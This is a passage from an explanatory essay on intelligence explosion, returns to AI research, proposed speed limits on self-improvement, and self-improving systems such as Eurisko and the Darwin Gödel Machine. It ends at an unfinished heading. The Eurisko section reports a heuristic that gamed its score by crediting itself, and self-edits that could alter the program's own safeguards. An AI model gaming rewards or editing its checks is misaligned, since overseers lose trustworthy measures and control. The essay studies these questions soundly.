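In the table's middle column, the first four generations belong to the second phase and the monthly doublings to the third. The column has no fourth phase because it unrealistically assumes that capability has no limit. If each version added a fixed amount instead of a percentage, the third phase would be a straight line.

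The fourth phase could begin well before AI nears the limits of intelligence itself, though people sometimes assume otherwise. Ord lists several lower ceilings, including what neural networks can do with a given amount of computing, what silicon chips can do, and what the available training data contains. The process might also stall because of a weakness in the AI that started it. Two explosions that look identical in the second phase could therefore end at very different levels.

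The phases make it harder to say when the Singularity would have happened. Growth changes most dramatically in the second phase, but most of the increase in capability might come in the third, after the curve has returned to its ordinary shape.

### The choice of ruler

All of this depends on A, and nobody knows how to measure intelligence on a scale where "twice as much" has an agreed meaning. For example, chess programs gain a steady number of rating points from each doubling of computing power, which counted earlier as some evidence for diminishing returns. But chess ratings are logarithmic, so a fixed gain in points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by a fixed factor. Ord points out that the same history of chess programs is linear when measured by ratings and exponential when measured by odds, and it isn't clear that either scale is the right one.

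Growth may thus count as super-exponential on one scale but not on another. The choice of scale matters less to whether growth has a singularity. If a quantity passes every finite level by some date, so does its logarithm, so a singularity on either of these scales is also one on the other.

This reassurance applies only when both measures can rise without limit. Suppose an AI gets 99% of its tasks right, then 99.9%, then 99.99%. The average number of tasks between failures rises from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000, and at 100% it becomes infinite. The number of tasks between failures would then have reached a singularity, even though the success rate had only risen to 100%.

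Ord has the same worry about the time horizon, a widely used measure from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with an infinite time horizon could do a certain range of computer tasks perfectly for as long as anyone liked, but it might still be poor at learning something new or having an original idea. A longer time horizon also wouldn't necessarily shorten generation times, since it measures duration, not speed.

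The economic models have a similar gap. They usually take A to be efficiency, which is easier to define than intelligence, so their equations describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour. A billion copies of a system that can't judge whether a research idea is any good might not do much better than a million. However, AI researchers could work on intelligence as well as efficiency, so Ord regards the models as something of a lower bound.

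### What a few years of data can show

Suppose that a reliable measure of AI capability rises by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after that. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability grows about 310-fold in the first year but never becomes infinite. The continuous equation nonetheless implies a future singularity, because in that equation a rising growth rate means p is above 1.

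We can't tell from any stretch of data whether there will be a singularity, because that depends on what happens at every later level of capability. Weak growth now could be followed by stronger growth later, or strong growth by weaker. Ord treats rising returns over some range as limited evidence for an explosion, and falling returns as limited evidence against one. He would also look at whether the returns themselves are changing and how far the generation time can still fall.

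Measurement error makes this worse near the borderline. Generation times that fall as 1/n never produce a singularity, but times that fall as 1/n^1.01 can. The two differ by less than 5% at the hundredth version. Measurements of AI capability are far too imprecise to detect that difference, and there have not been a hundred generations to measure.

An explosion can also look like ordinary growth for a long time. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models a world in which people add to knowledge at a steady pace, computers add to it in proportion to their speed, and each addition to knowledge multiplies that speed. If people alone would double computer speed every two years, its growth rate 14 years before the singularity is less than 1% above what people would achieve alone. It is 14% higher six years before the singularity and 55% higher three years before.

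Moravec thought the assumption that every addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He tried several weaker assumptions, and the singularity disappeared only when speed was merely proportional to knowledge. It still occurred when speed rose with the square of knowledge. These results may overstate how hard a singularity is to avoid, because his equations are continuous. They assume that every gain immediately speeds up further progress, which leaves out the delay that matters most in Ord's version.

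None of this would help a government decide whether to worry. If AI research went ten times faster, with no change in the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. A measure that used to double every year would double about every five weeks. The generation time would stay at a tenth of its old length, which rules out a singularity, but as Ord says, many of the dangers would be present anyway. Safety research and the institutions meant to respond to it would also have to move about ten times faster.

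### Reporting the generation time, and setting a minimum

Ord suggests that governments might require the leading laboratories to disclose their generation times, especially for pretraining and for a later stage of training in which models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. This would have an advantage over most attempts to track AI progress, because it requires calendar dates and not a theory of intelligence. A laboratory would still have to decide what counts as one generation. It may improve the software around a model every week while its next big training run takes months, so a single overall figure would be more misleading than informative.

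A government could also stop the generation time from falling. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He uses the term for models that build their successors, which then build their own, without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI can't yet do this but may be able to soon.

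Under his suggested limit, a frontier model significantly more capable than its predecessors could not help improve future models until perhaps 60 to 90 days had passed, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for its own new frontier models, and that this wait could grow over time.

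This would set a minimum generation time. A chain of models in which each helps to build the next could have only about four links a year with a 90-day wait, or about six with a 60-day wait. No such chain can lead to a finite-time singularity. How much the wait slows progress depends on how much better each model is than the last. If each were 10% better, capability could rise by 46% a year with the longer wait and 77% with the shorter one. If each were twice as good, capability could rise 16-fold or 64-fold. The schedule that reached 1,806 in two years had six months between versions, about twice the longer of Amodei's two waits.

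Research can continue during the wait, because a company can keep using its older models. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if applied throughout takeoff, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These are medians of very wide distributions. Lifland supports having a wait but wants a longer one.

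In both cases, the rule delays fully automated research by roughly the length of a single wait, even though it applies to every generation. This makes sense if the older models are nearly as good as the newest. When capability doubles every year, a three-month-old model is still 84% as capable as the newest one, so the company loses little by being restricted to it. When capability doubles every month, a three-month-old model is only an eighth as capable. The rule would therefore have most of its effect once progress had become very fast.

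For the same reason, elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine a wait of this kind with a limit on the share of a company's computers used to make AI more capable. The limit would slow research immediately, and the wait would matter more later. If they could have only one, they might slightly prefer the limit, but they consider the two about equally good.

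Amodei's rule covers models with "significantly greater" capabilities, but twelve monthly versions, each 6% better than the last, add up to a doubling, and perhaps none of them would count as significant. Lifland's estimate assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, an assumption he calls generous. A regulator could close this loophole by comparing each new model with the last one that completed the wait, rather than with the previous month's release.

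## How fast could staged development go once AI does the research?

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, March 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to work out how quickly AI would improve if AI systems did all the research and their developer bought no more chips. This is an almost pure case of staged development. Automated researchers make ordinary improvements to AI software one after another, and the argument doesn't require a sudden jump. Eth and Davidson still thought it fairly likely that progress would keep accelerating, perhaps until AI software was doubling every few days.

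"Software" here means everything except the hardware: the network's design, the training method, the data, and the scaffold around the finished model.

### One researcher, one paper a month

In one toy model, a company starts with enough computers to run one artificial researcher, which writes one paper a month. The papers contain small improvements that reduce the computing power the researcher needs. After two papers, the same computers can run two researchers.

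The next doubling is harder, because researchers have already used the easy ideas. If it takes six papers, two researchers need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes eighteen papers, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce keeps growing but progress slows, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle.

Now suppose ideas get harder to find more gradually, so that the second doubling takes three papers and the third takes four and a half. Two researchers need six or seven weeks for the second doubling, and four researchers need about five weeks for the third. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so the whole infinite series ends eight months after it began.

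Progress is steady if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last. If it takes fewer than that, progress speeds up.

### Returns to research

Economists express the same thing as the returns to research, or r, which is the number of times AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software has doubled when the same hardware can do twice as much useful research, either because it runs twice as many copies of the AI or because of an equally valuable gain in ability.

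The condition for acceleration follows in four steps:

1. By the definition of r, one doubling of software requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. This is true of every doubling, so each one takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last.
3. By the time it begins, the amount of AI labour has doubled.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the last.

When r = 1, that ratio is 1 and every doubling takes the same time. When r is above 1, the ratio is below 1, so progress speeds up. When r is below 1, the ratio is above 1, and each doubling takes longer than the last. In the growth equation, r is λ/β, so r > 1 means λ > β.

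Suppose the first doubling takes four months and that twice as many researchers always do twice as much work. Ten doublings give a 1,024-fold improvement.

| r | First five doublings | All ten doublings | The tenth alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 months | 13 months | 5 days |
| 1.2 | 16 months | 25 months | 6 weeks |
| 1 | 20 months | 40 months | 4 months |
| 0.7 | 40 months | 18 years | nearly 5 years |

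These schedules would be hard to tell apart early on. The first two doublings take about seven months at r = 2 and about nine at r = 0.7, and measurement error could easily hide that difference.

If researchers duplicate one another's work, r still determines whether progress accelerates, but any acceleration is weaker. With r = 2 and λ = 0.5, doubling the workforce raises output by only 41%, and the ten doublings take about 21 months instead of 13.

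A fizzle can also be fast at first. Eth and Davidson estimated that AI software was doubling about every six months, and guessed that the sudden increase in labour might cut this to a month or two. Starting from one month, with r at 0.7, the first five doublings take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Systems that could already do all of AI research at the start would therefore improve AI software 32-fold in ten months, before the slowdown became obvious.

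### How many researchers would there be?

The initial burst depends on the size of the new workforce. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimated its size from the number of tokens, or fragments of words, that a developer's computers can produce. OpenAI could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues' estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million.

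This assumes that an expert-level system costs about as much to run as present models do. Eth and Davidson warned that the first such system might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people, roughly as many as the leading companies already have on their research staff. The burst would come later, once the system became cheaper to run.

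### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, the median improvement across all kinds of algorithms was about 28% a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. This suggests an r of 4, although Eth and Davidson advise treating that estimate with great caution.

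They put more weight on estimates by Epoch AI, a research group. Its central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing AI needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

These figures mostly leave out fine-tuning, scaffolding and new abilities. Eth and Davidson thought that including them might double r, and perhaps double it again, which gave them a range of about 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2, because researchers' computing power was growing throughout the period of historical progress. If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings take 13 months when r is 2 and 341 years when r is 0.5.

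*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Its central estimates, which Chan and colleagues use, run from 1.2 to 1.9. Two of the three 90% ranges extend below 1, one as far as 0.38. Ho and Whitfill also found serious problems with the data. They measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in each field, which leaves out anyone whose employer keeps its research secret.

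The growth in computing power probably matters more than the head count. If some of the software gains happened only because researchers had larger computers, the estimates of r are too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which brings large gains when computing power is plentiful but fairly small ones when it isn't.

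They nevertheless calculate that if r stayed at its estimated level, with no other bottlenecks, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about 17 months of full automation. The calculation uses an average λ of 1.40, which is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by about 2.6, when duplicated work should keep the figure below two. With the same r and a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

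So the evidence favours an r somewhat above 1, but not by enough to rule out a fizzle. Each of the next three difficulties could slow progress even if r is high.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. Twenty million artificial researchers would have to share the computing available for that work.

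How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can replace more computing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so more researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Their other model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, and in it the two are strong complements, so extra researchers accomplish very little without more computing power.

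Better algorithms don't let a company run more useful experiments if each one has to be a fixed fraction of the size of its largest possible training run. Suppose that fraction is 1%. A tenfold gain in efficiency lets the company run the same experiment with a tenth of the compute, but it also lets the company train a model that is effectively ten times larger. The next experiment has to be large enough to be informative about that model, so it takes as much compute as experiments did before the gain.

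Small experiments may be more informative than this. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 very accurately from models that used less than a thousandth as much computing power. Eth and Davidson also expect abundant AI labour to get more out of each experiment, for instance by finding mistakes before it starts or stopping it once the answer is clear. These savings are plausible, but once a company checks its experiments carefully, it can't make the same savings again. To keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips, it would have to go on finding ways to learn more from each unit of computing.

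### Three months of training

Training a frontier model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. At r = 2, the tenth doubling in the table takes five days, which is too short for such a run.

The length of a training run is partly a choice, however. A developer can use a gain in efficiency to train a better model, to finish sooner, or both. Suppose efficiency doubles between runs and the developer splits each doubling evenly between the two, so that every run takes about 71% as long as the previous one. Starting from three months, ten runs then take about ten months in total, and the tenth takes four days. If the developer put all the gains into better models, the ten runs would take two and a half years.

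If developers split a 1,024-fold gain in efficiency equally between shorter and larger training runs, training time falls 32-fold, but effective training increases only 32-fold. Eth and Davidson think developers would accept this smaller increase during an explosion, because a model that took three months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one. By Ord's theorem, a literal singularity would need the intervals to keep shrinking towards zero, but a thousandfold improvement would not.

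Developers can also improve a model between long training runs. On particular tasks, some changes to fine-tuning, prompting or scaffolding have improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training computation would, and a few have matched an increase of about a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far such improvements can go. They also say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back progress, which makes this the least studied of the main limits.

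### The work that AI can't do yet

So far the calculations have assumed that AI does everything. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, even infinitely fast AI can speed research up only tenfold, because people will spend all their time on that tenth. If AI does 99% of the work, the limit is a hundredfold. This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program can run if only part of it speeds up.

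A similar limit applies to partial improvements in AI software. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes, of which AI can improve only one. If the two initially cost the same and AI makes one a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls by about half, and further improvements to that process barely reduce it. The early fall could be mistaken for the start of an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt, and think spurts are likely because AI will be better at some parts of the job than others.

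*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates research tasks that AI can perform from those that only people can do. More efficient software provides more labour for the automated tasks, but extra copies are little help with a task that none of them can do. Automating that task takes a gain in capability, which most estimates of r don't measure. Chan and colleagues point out that the estimates could also be too low for this reason. If a million mediocre researchers can't replace a genius, an improvement that turned them all into geniuses would help far more than adding another million mediocre ones.

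The AI Futures Project uses a ladder of stages to describe the order in which AI might take over. The rungs are levels of ability, so a developer might need several versions to climb one of them, or might climb two with a single version:

- An automated coder can replace all the programmers at a leading AI company, but people still decide what is worth trying.
- A superhuman AI researcher can do the whole research job, including choosing the experiments, and makes the human researchers unnecessary.
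- A superintelligent AI researcher is further above the company's best human researcher than that person is above the typical one, by a factor of two.
- The next rung is an AI that at least matches the top human experts at virtually all mental work, not just AI research.
- Artificial superintelligence exceeds the best people at virtually all such work, by twice the gap between them and the typical professional.

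Most of the calculations about r start at the second rung. At the first, an AI company has almost unlimited programming but a limited supply of good judgement and computing power. By Amdahl's law, those shortages limit the overall speed-up, which might be modest even with a very impressive system. The threshold reading fits the second rung best, since the first system to reach it could in principle continue development without human researchers, but many useful coding systems would have come before it.

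### Adding chips and money

Davidson's 2023 model, which gave the three-year estimate for going from 20% to 100% of human jobs, was broader than his work with Eth. According to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, it covered hardware research, rising spending on computers and the effects of partial automation. The later software-only models are simpler and probably easier to check, but leave out most of the economy.

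*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds the economy back into the analysis. In its model, progress in one area helps research in others. For example, better software can help design chips, and better chips can then run more of the software. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if neither would be enough alone.

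A simple simulation fitted to recent AI trends reached a singularity within six years when software research was fully automated and just 5% of research in other sectors was automated. The researchers also found that tasks which resist automation don't prevent this, provided that the automation of other tasks advances fast enough. This condition is important because nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation or for how long.

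*Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, another Forethought paper, gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress on its own. The odds are about 50% for software, 65% for improvements in chip technology and 80% for the production of more chips. The loops most likely to work are also the slowest, since new factories take years to build. An explosion that has to wait for factories would give people much longer to react than one that needs only software, and it would be harder to hide.

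### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Estimates of r are about what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already helps enough for its progress to accelerate without any growth in human labour or computing power.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI ability by combining many benchmarks into one score. It rises by about seven points each time algorithms become three times as efficient. Research effort and efficiency have both been tripling every year, so r is about 1. For the loop to sustain itself, AI's contribution alone would have to triple research effort with each seven-point rise, an increase of about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, so a seven-point rise less than doubles research effort.

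The loop would therefore need to be about 1.7 times as strong. They call this a rough calculation and add that the 9% has been rising lately, so the loop could cross the threshold soon.

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is much more doubtful. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) refers to the same model but thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. That is three to six times the 1.7-fold shortfall that Cunningham and colleagues found. The uncertain number in the model is how much a better AI adds to research, and the companies that could measure it best have published very little about what they spend on each part of their research. One or two good models could close a 1.7-fold shortfall, but a tenfold one might last for many generations of models.

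Naam still expects AI to improve far faster than almost any other technology. He thinks better AI may be needed just to keep progress at its present pace, because each advance takes more resources than the last. If that is right, AI could do most of the research at every leading company without progress visibly speeding up. He says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

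### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, agrees that AI is improving itself but expects much of the benefit to be lost. He argues in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, that an intelligence explosion needs a loop that is closed, amplifies itself, and keeps running without losing efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions.

One source of friction is that AI agents are best at improving a single score, while a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. When he was a doctoral student, there was great excitement about AutoML, methods for automatically finding better network designs and settings, but it never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not to replace top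 researchers soon.

He also doubts that a company can make good use of so many artificial researchers. Someone who directs three or four agents gets much more done, and some people can direct thirty or forty, but hardly anyone could think of three or four hundred useful tasks every day. He expects the AIs to run into the same problem, because copies of one model tend to have similar ideas. In the growth equation, this is an argument for a low λ. If λ were 0.25, ten thousand times as many researchers would produce only ten times as much.

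Lambert's remaining objection is that people decide who gets the computers, and they are unlikely to give an AI billions of dollars' worth for unsupervised experiments. He admits that this is a fairly small source of friction. It may also be the easiest to remove, since a company might change its mind very quickly if it believed its rivals were about to give their AIs that many computers.

Lambert predicts that progress will look "more linear than exponential", but the implications depend on how progress is measured. If software efficiency rose in a straight line, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, which corresponds to an r of 0.5, the bottom of Eth and Davidson's range. If the Epoch index rose in a straight line, efficiency would be growing exponentially and r would be 1. This second case is close to what has already been happening, and would still produce a very large change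 within a decade. He thinks AI could soon be able to replace most remote workers without a fast takeoff.

There is also newer evidence on his question of how much research AI can do alone. According to an Anthropic report that Chan and colleagues cite, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work on its own, with only broad human oversight, in March 2026 and 26% by August.

### Can AI research be scored?

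The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a conversation published on 24 November, Patel (2026) answers several readers who thought this far too optimistic. One, who used AI at work every day, said he saw no sign of such progress.

Patel largely accepts the observation. He says that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. He claims that computers can check many results in AI research, as they can in mathematics, so AI may become very good at AI research while remaining bad at most jobs. It could then produce systems that are better at everything else. He imagines AI researchers making as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which took about six years. That would be a sixfold speed-up, less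 than Chan and colleagues get from their equations.

This answers the reader but not Lambert, who doubts that checkable results lead to better researchers. Cindy Wu made a similar objection to Patel on X. She argued that most of the work in building general AI is turning a vague aim into a measure that a model can't cheat on. Someone still has to choose that measure, even for an AI that is excellent at raising its score.

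Patel replies that good scores already exist. In pretraining, for instance, developers measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. He suggests others, such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether an AI trained only on texts written before 1700 can work out general relativity. He adds that improvements found on narrow tests often prove useful everywhere. Researchers invented the transformer for translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems.

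These examples are good evidence that a narrow test can lead to a general advance, but weaker evidence that it usually does, because we remember the transformer and have forgotten most of the methods that only raised translation scores. People also had to notice which methods were worth trying elsewhere. Lambert makes the related point that a model can get better at predicting text without becoming more useful to its users.

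Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the gains in data came from improved filtering and from model-generated text. AI researchers can do this work without being experts in anything else, so an automated researcher could presumably do it too.

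But the study covers public data and pretraining, while much recent progress has come from later training on problems with checkable answers. Chan and colleagues think this kind of training suits AI research because an agent can change some code, run it and see whether it works. In biology and similar fields, feedback may be slow, noisy or expensive. Cunningham and colleagues say it is possible that AI's progress would then speed up in improving algorithms but not in most of the work that people pay for. That would satisfy Patel's condition for progress in AI research, but it might take much longer to become a Singularity in Vinge's sense.

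## What has happened when programs were set to improve themselves?

Douglas Lenat started work on Eurisko in 1976 because his earlier program, AM, had stopped making progress. AM explored elementary mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next, but it couldn't write new heuristics for the areas it reached. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalls that AM seemed to bring superintelligent machines "to our doorstep", but that no automated super-mathematicians followed. Lenat designed Eurisko to discover heuristics as well as concepts.

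Lenat (1983) explains in *EURISKO* that the program stored heuristics in the same form as numbers and warships, so heuristics could act on other heuristics. One heuristic had succeeded so often that another prompted Eurisko to make it more general. Eurisko did this by replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or", so the new version seemed relevant much more often but was no more useful. Eurisko then deleted the new version and wrote several heuristics that would each have prevented the mistake. After a trial period it kept two of them, including one against ever replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. This arguably counts as recursive self-improvement even in Yampolskiy's strict sense, because the program got better at improving itself, though it had only learned to avoid one kind of mistake.

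Eurisko could also change some of its own code and the categories in which it stored information. Lenat let it edit the code that controlled what it worked on next, but this "always resulted in bugs". He eventually realised that one early heuristic had risen almost to the maximum score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture. Eurisko could have edited any ordinary safeguard, so Lenat finally protected a small amount of code from editing.

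### A fleet of 96 ships

Eurisko is best known for winning a tournament in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of warships, subject to more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand and gave Eurisko a sensible fleet of twenty large ships to start from. The program varied the design, simulated battles and turned the differences between winners and losers into new heuristics. This took about 1,300 hours of computing.

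Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons. In a typical battle, 20 opposing ships sank about 15 of them in the first exchange of fire and lost five. After five exchanges, no opposing ships were left. The fleet won the national tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers then changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982, mostly with fast ships that had no armour.

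Eurisko had mainly found loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat thought that little of this would apply to real navies.

Lenat also did a lot of the work. Every morning he went through the night's results, deleting heuristics he considered invalid and rewarding those he liked. He credited himself with about 60% of the win and Eurisko with 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. A profile from the Alicia Patterson Foundation mentions "some help from its inventor", which understates his role.

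### Why Eurisko stalled

Eurisko achieved less in mathematics. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, but Lenat was disappointed that none was both powerful and specific to mathematics. Eurisko occasionally improved its own code, but most of its changes were useless or introduced bugs.

Lenat's first explanation was the way the program stored its knowledge. A random change to a long piece of code nearly always breaks it, but a change to a short piece with a clear purpose has a reasonable chance of being useful. Over six years he split the heuristics into smaller parts, reducing their average length from 60 lines of code to three, and good new heuristics began to appear. Eurisko contributed some of the new categories, but Lenat did much of the redesign that made its self-improvement work.

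Lenat (1989) gave a second explanation in *When Will Machines Learn?*, which asks why learning programs don't "just keep on going and become generally intelligent". He answered that people learn at the edge of what they already know, and that Eurisko knew only a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows. Cyc was meant to supply the missing knowledge, which people would enter by hand. He expected Cyc to reach a crossover after ten years and then learn mostly on its own, and he jokingly gave the date as 1 September 1994. So he too was planning a kind of seed AI, one that would take off once it knew enough.

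Yudkowsky and Hanson drew opposite lessons from this in 2008. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI yet built, and that it failed because it lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people search efficiently. On this reading, Eurisko was an early seed AI that started too far below the threshold. Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that anyone so impressed by Eurisko should take its creator's conclusion seriously. That conclusion fit his own view that content matters more than clever design. But he conceded that Cyc still seemed to have only a small part of our common-sense knowledge, fourteen years after the crossover was due.

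Eurisko's failure doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, since a program that lacks both insight and knowledge would stall under either. It is evidence against the simpler idea that access to its own code is enough to start a program on runaway self-improvement. Outsiders couldn't examine Eurisko much further for decades, because Lenat kept the code private and later said he had no copy. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes a search that began in November 2023 and found the code in public archives. People can now run Eurisko again.

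### An agent that edits itself

Language models have much of the general knowledge that Eurisko lacked, so a self-editing program built around one is a fairly good test of Lenat's second explanation. Zhang, Hu and colleagues built such a program in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). It is named after the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are nearly always impossible in practice, so Zhang and Hu's program tests each change instead.

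It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software that lets it run commands and edit files. Each round goes like this:

1. The search picks an agent from an archive of earlier ones, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent examines records of its own attempts at test problems and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
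4. The new agent attempts a set of coding problems. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The agents could rewrite their tools and their way of working, but not the language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment), the rules of the search or the test. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its problems from SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

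The gains are probably real but slightly overstated. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot problems used during the search but only 30.7% on the whole test, while the first agent did about equally well on both. Picking the best of eighty agents on a small test partly selects for luck. Zhang and colleagues had also started from a deliberately simple agent, which left plenty of room for improvement. For instance, it learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, and to make several attempts and choose the best. The final agent was roughly as good as the best openly available agent designed by people, but not as good as the best private ones.

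Their most informative experiment kept the original agent in charge of making all the changes. The agents it produced improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. When the improved agents did the editing, the gains lasted longer, which is good evidence that some of the improvement fed back into the process. Dropping the archive and always building on the latest working agent did worse, because one bad change made all the later ones harder. In the full version, the line that led to the best agent got worse at rounds 4 and 56 before recovering.

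A run took about two weeks, or roughly four hours for each new agent. Zhang and colleagues say nobody knows whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run.

Later systems have loosened some of the restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, not just by the agent's own score. Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while working on a problem. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, another 2026 system, which can modify even its own procedure for making modifications. Lenat had wanted Eurisko to do the same, and in Hyperagents it brought gains in several subjects.

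### Improving the training of other models

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, tries to improve whatever program a user gives it. A language model produces variations on the better programs in a population, an evaluator scores them, and the best survive to the next round. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), mathematicians use it to search for new constructions. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) reports that it has also improved data-centre scheduling, circuit design and routines for multiplying matrices. Multiplying matrices is most of the arithmetic in training a language model. AlphaEvolve runs on Google's language models, so it was improving part of the process that trains models like its own.

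This is a loose loop, because a faster routine makes training cheaper but doesn't make AlphaEvolve better at finding the next one unless Google uses the savings to train a better model. A chip can also multiply matrices only so fast, however good the routine. And people have to set up each search by writing the instructions, the starting program and the evaluator, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes. This setup can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions.

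Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, tried something simpler in March 2026. He told a coding agent to improve the program that trains a small language model. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 useful changes. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the changes also worked together on a larger model, cutting the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

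That is a saving of 11%, or a bit over half a percent for each successful change. Six such rounds would halve the training time if each saved the same percentage, but the easy changes usually come first. The bigger limitation is that the agent was improving a different model from the one it ran on. The model it was training was far too small to take over the experiments, so the agent would have begun a second round no more capable than before.

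*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several other experiments of this type. In AIDE2, from the company Weco, one loop improves the tools and instructions that a second loop uses to run experiments. Other agents have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of models about the size of GPT-2, and at using a weaker model to train a stronger one. In all of these experiments the agent has a numerical score to improve, and Kirgis and colleagues wanted to know how agents would do without one.

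### Six days to write a paper

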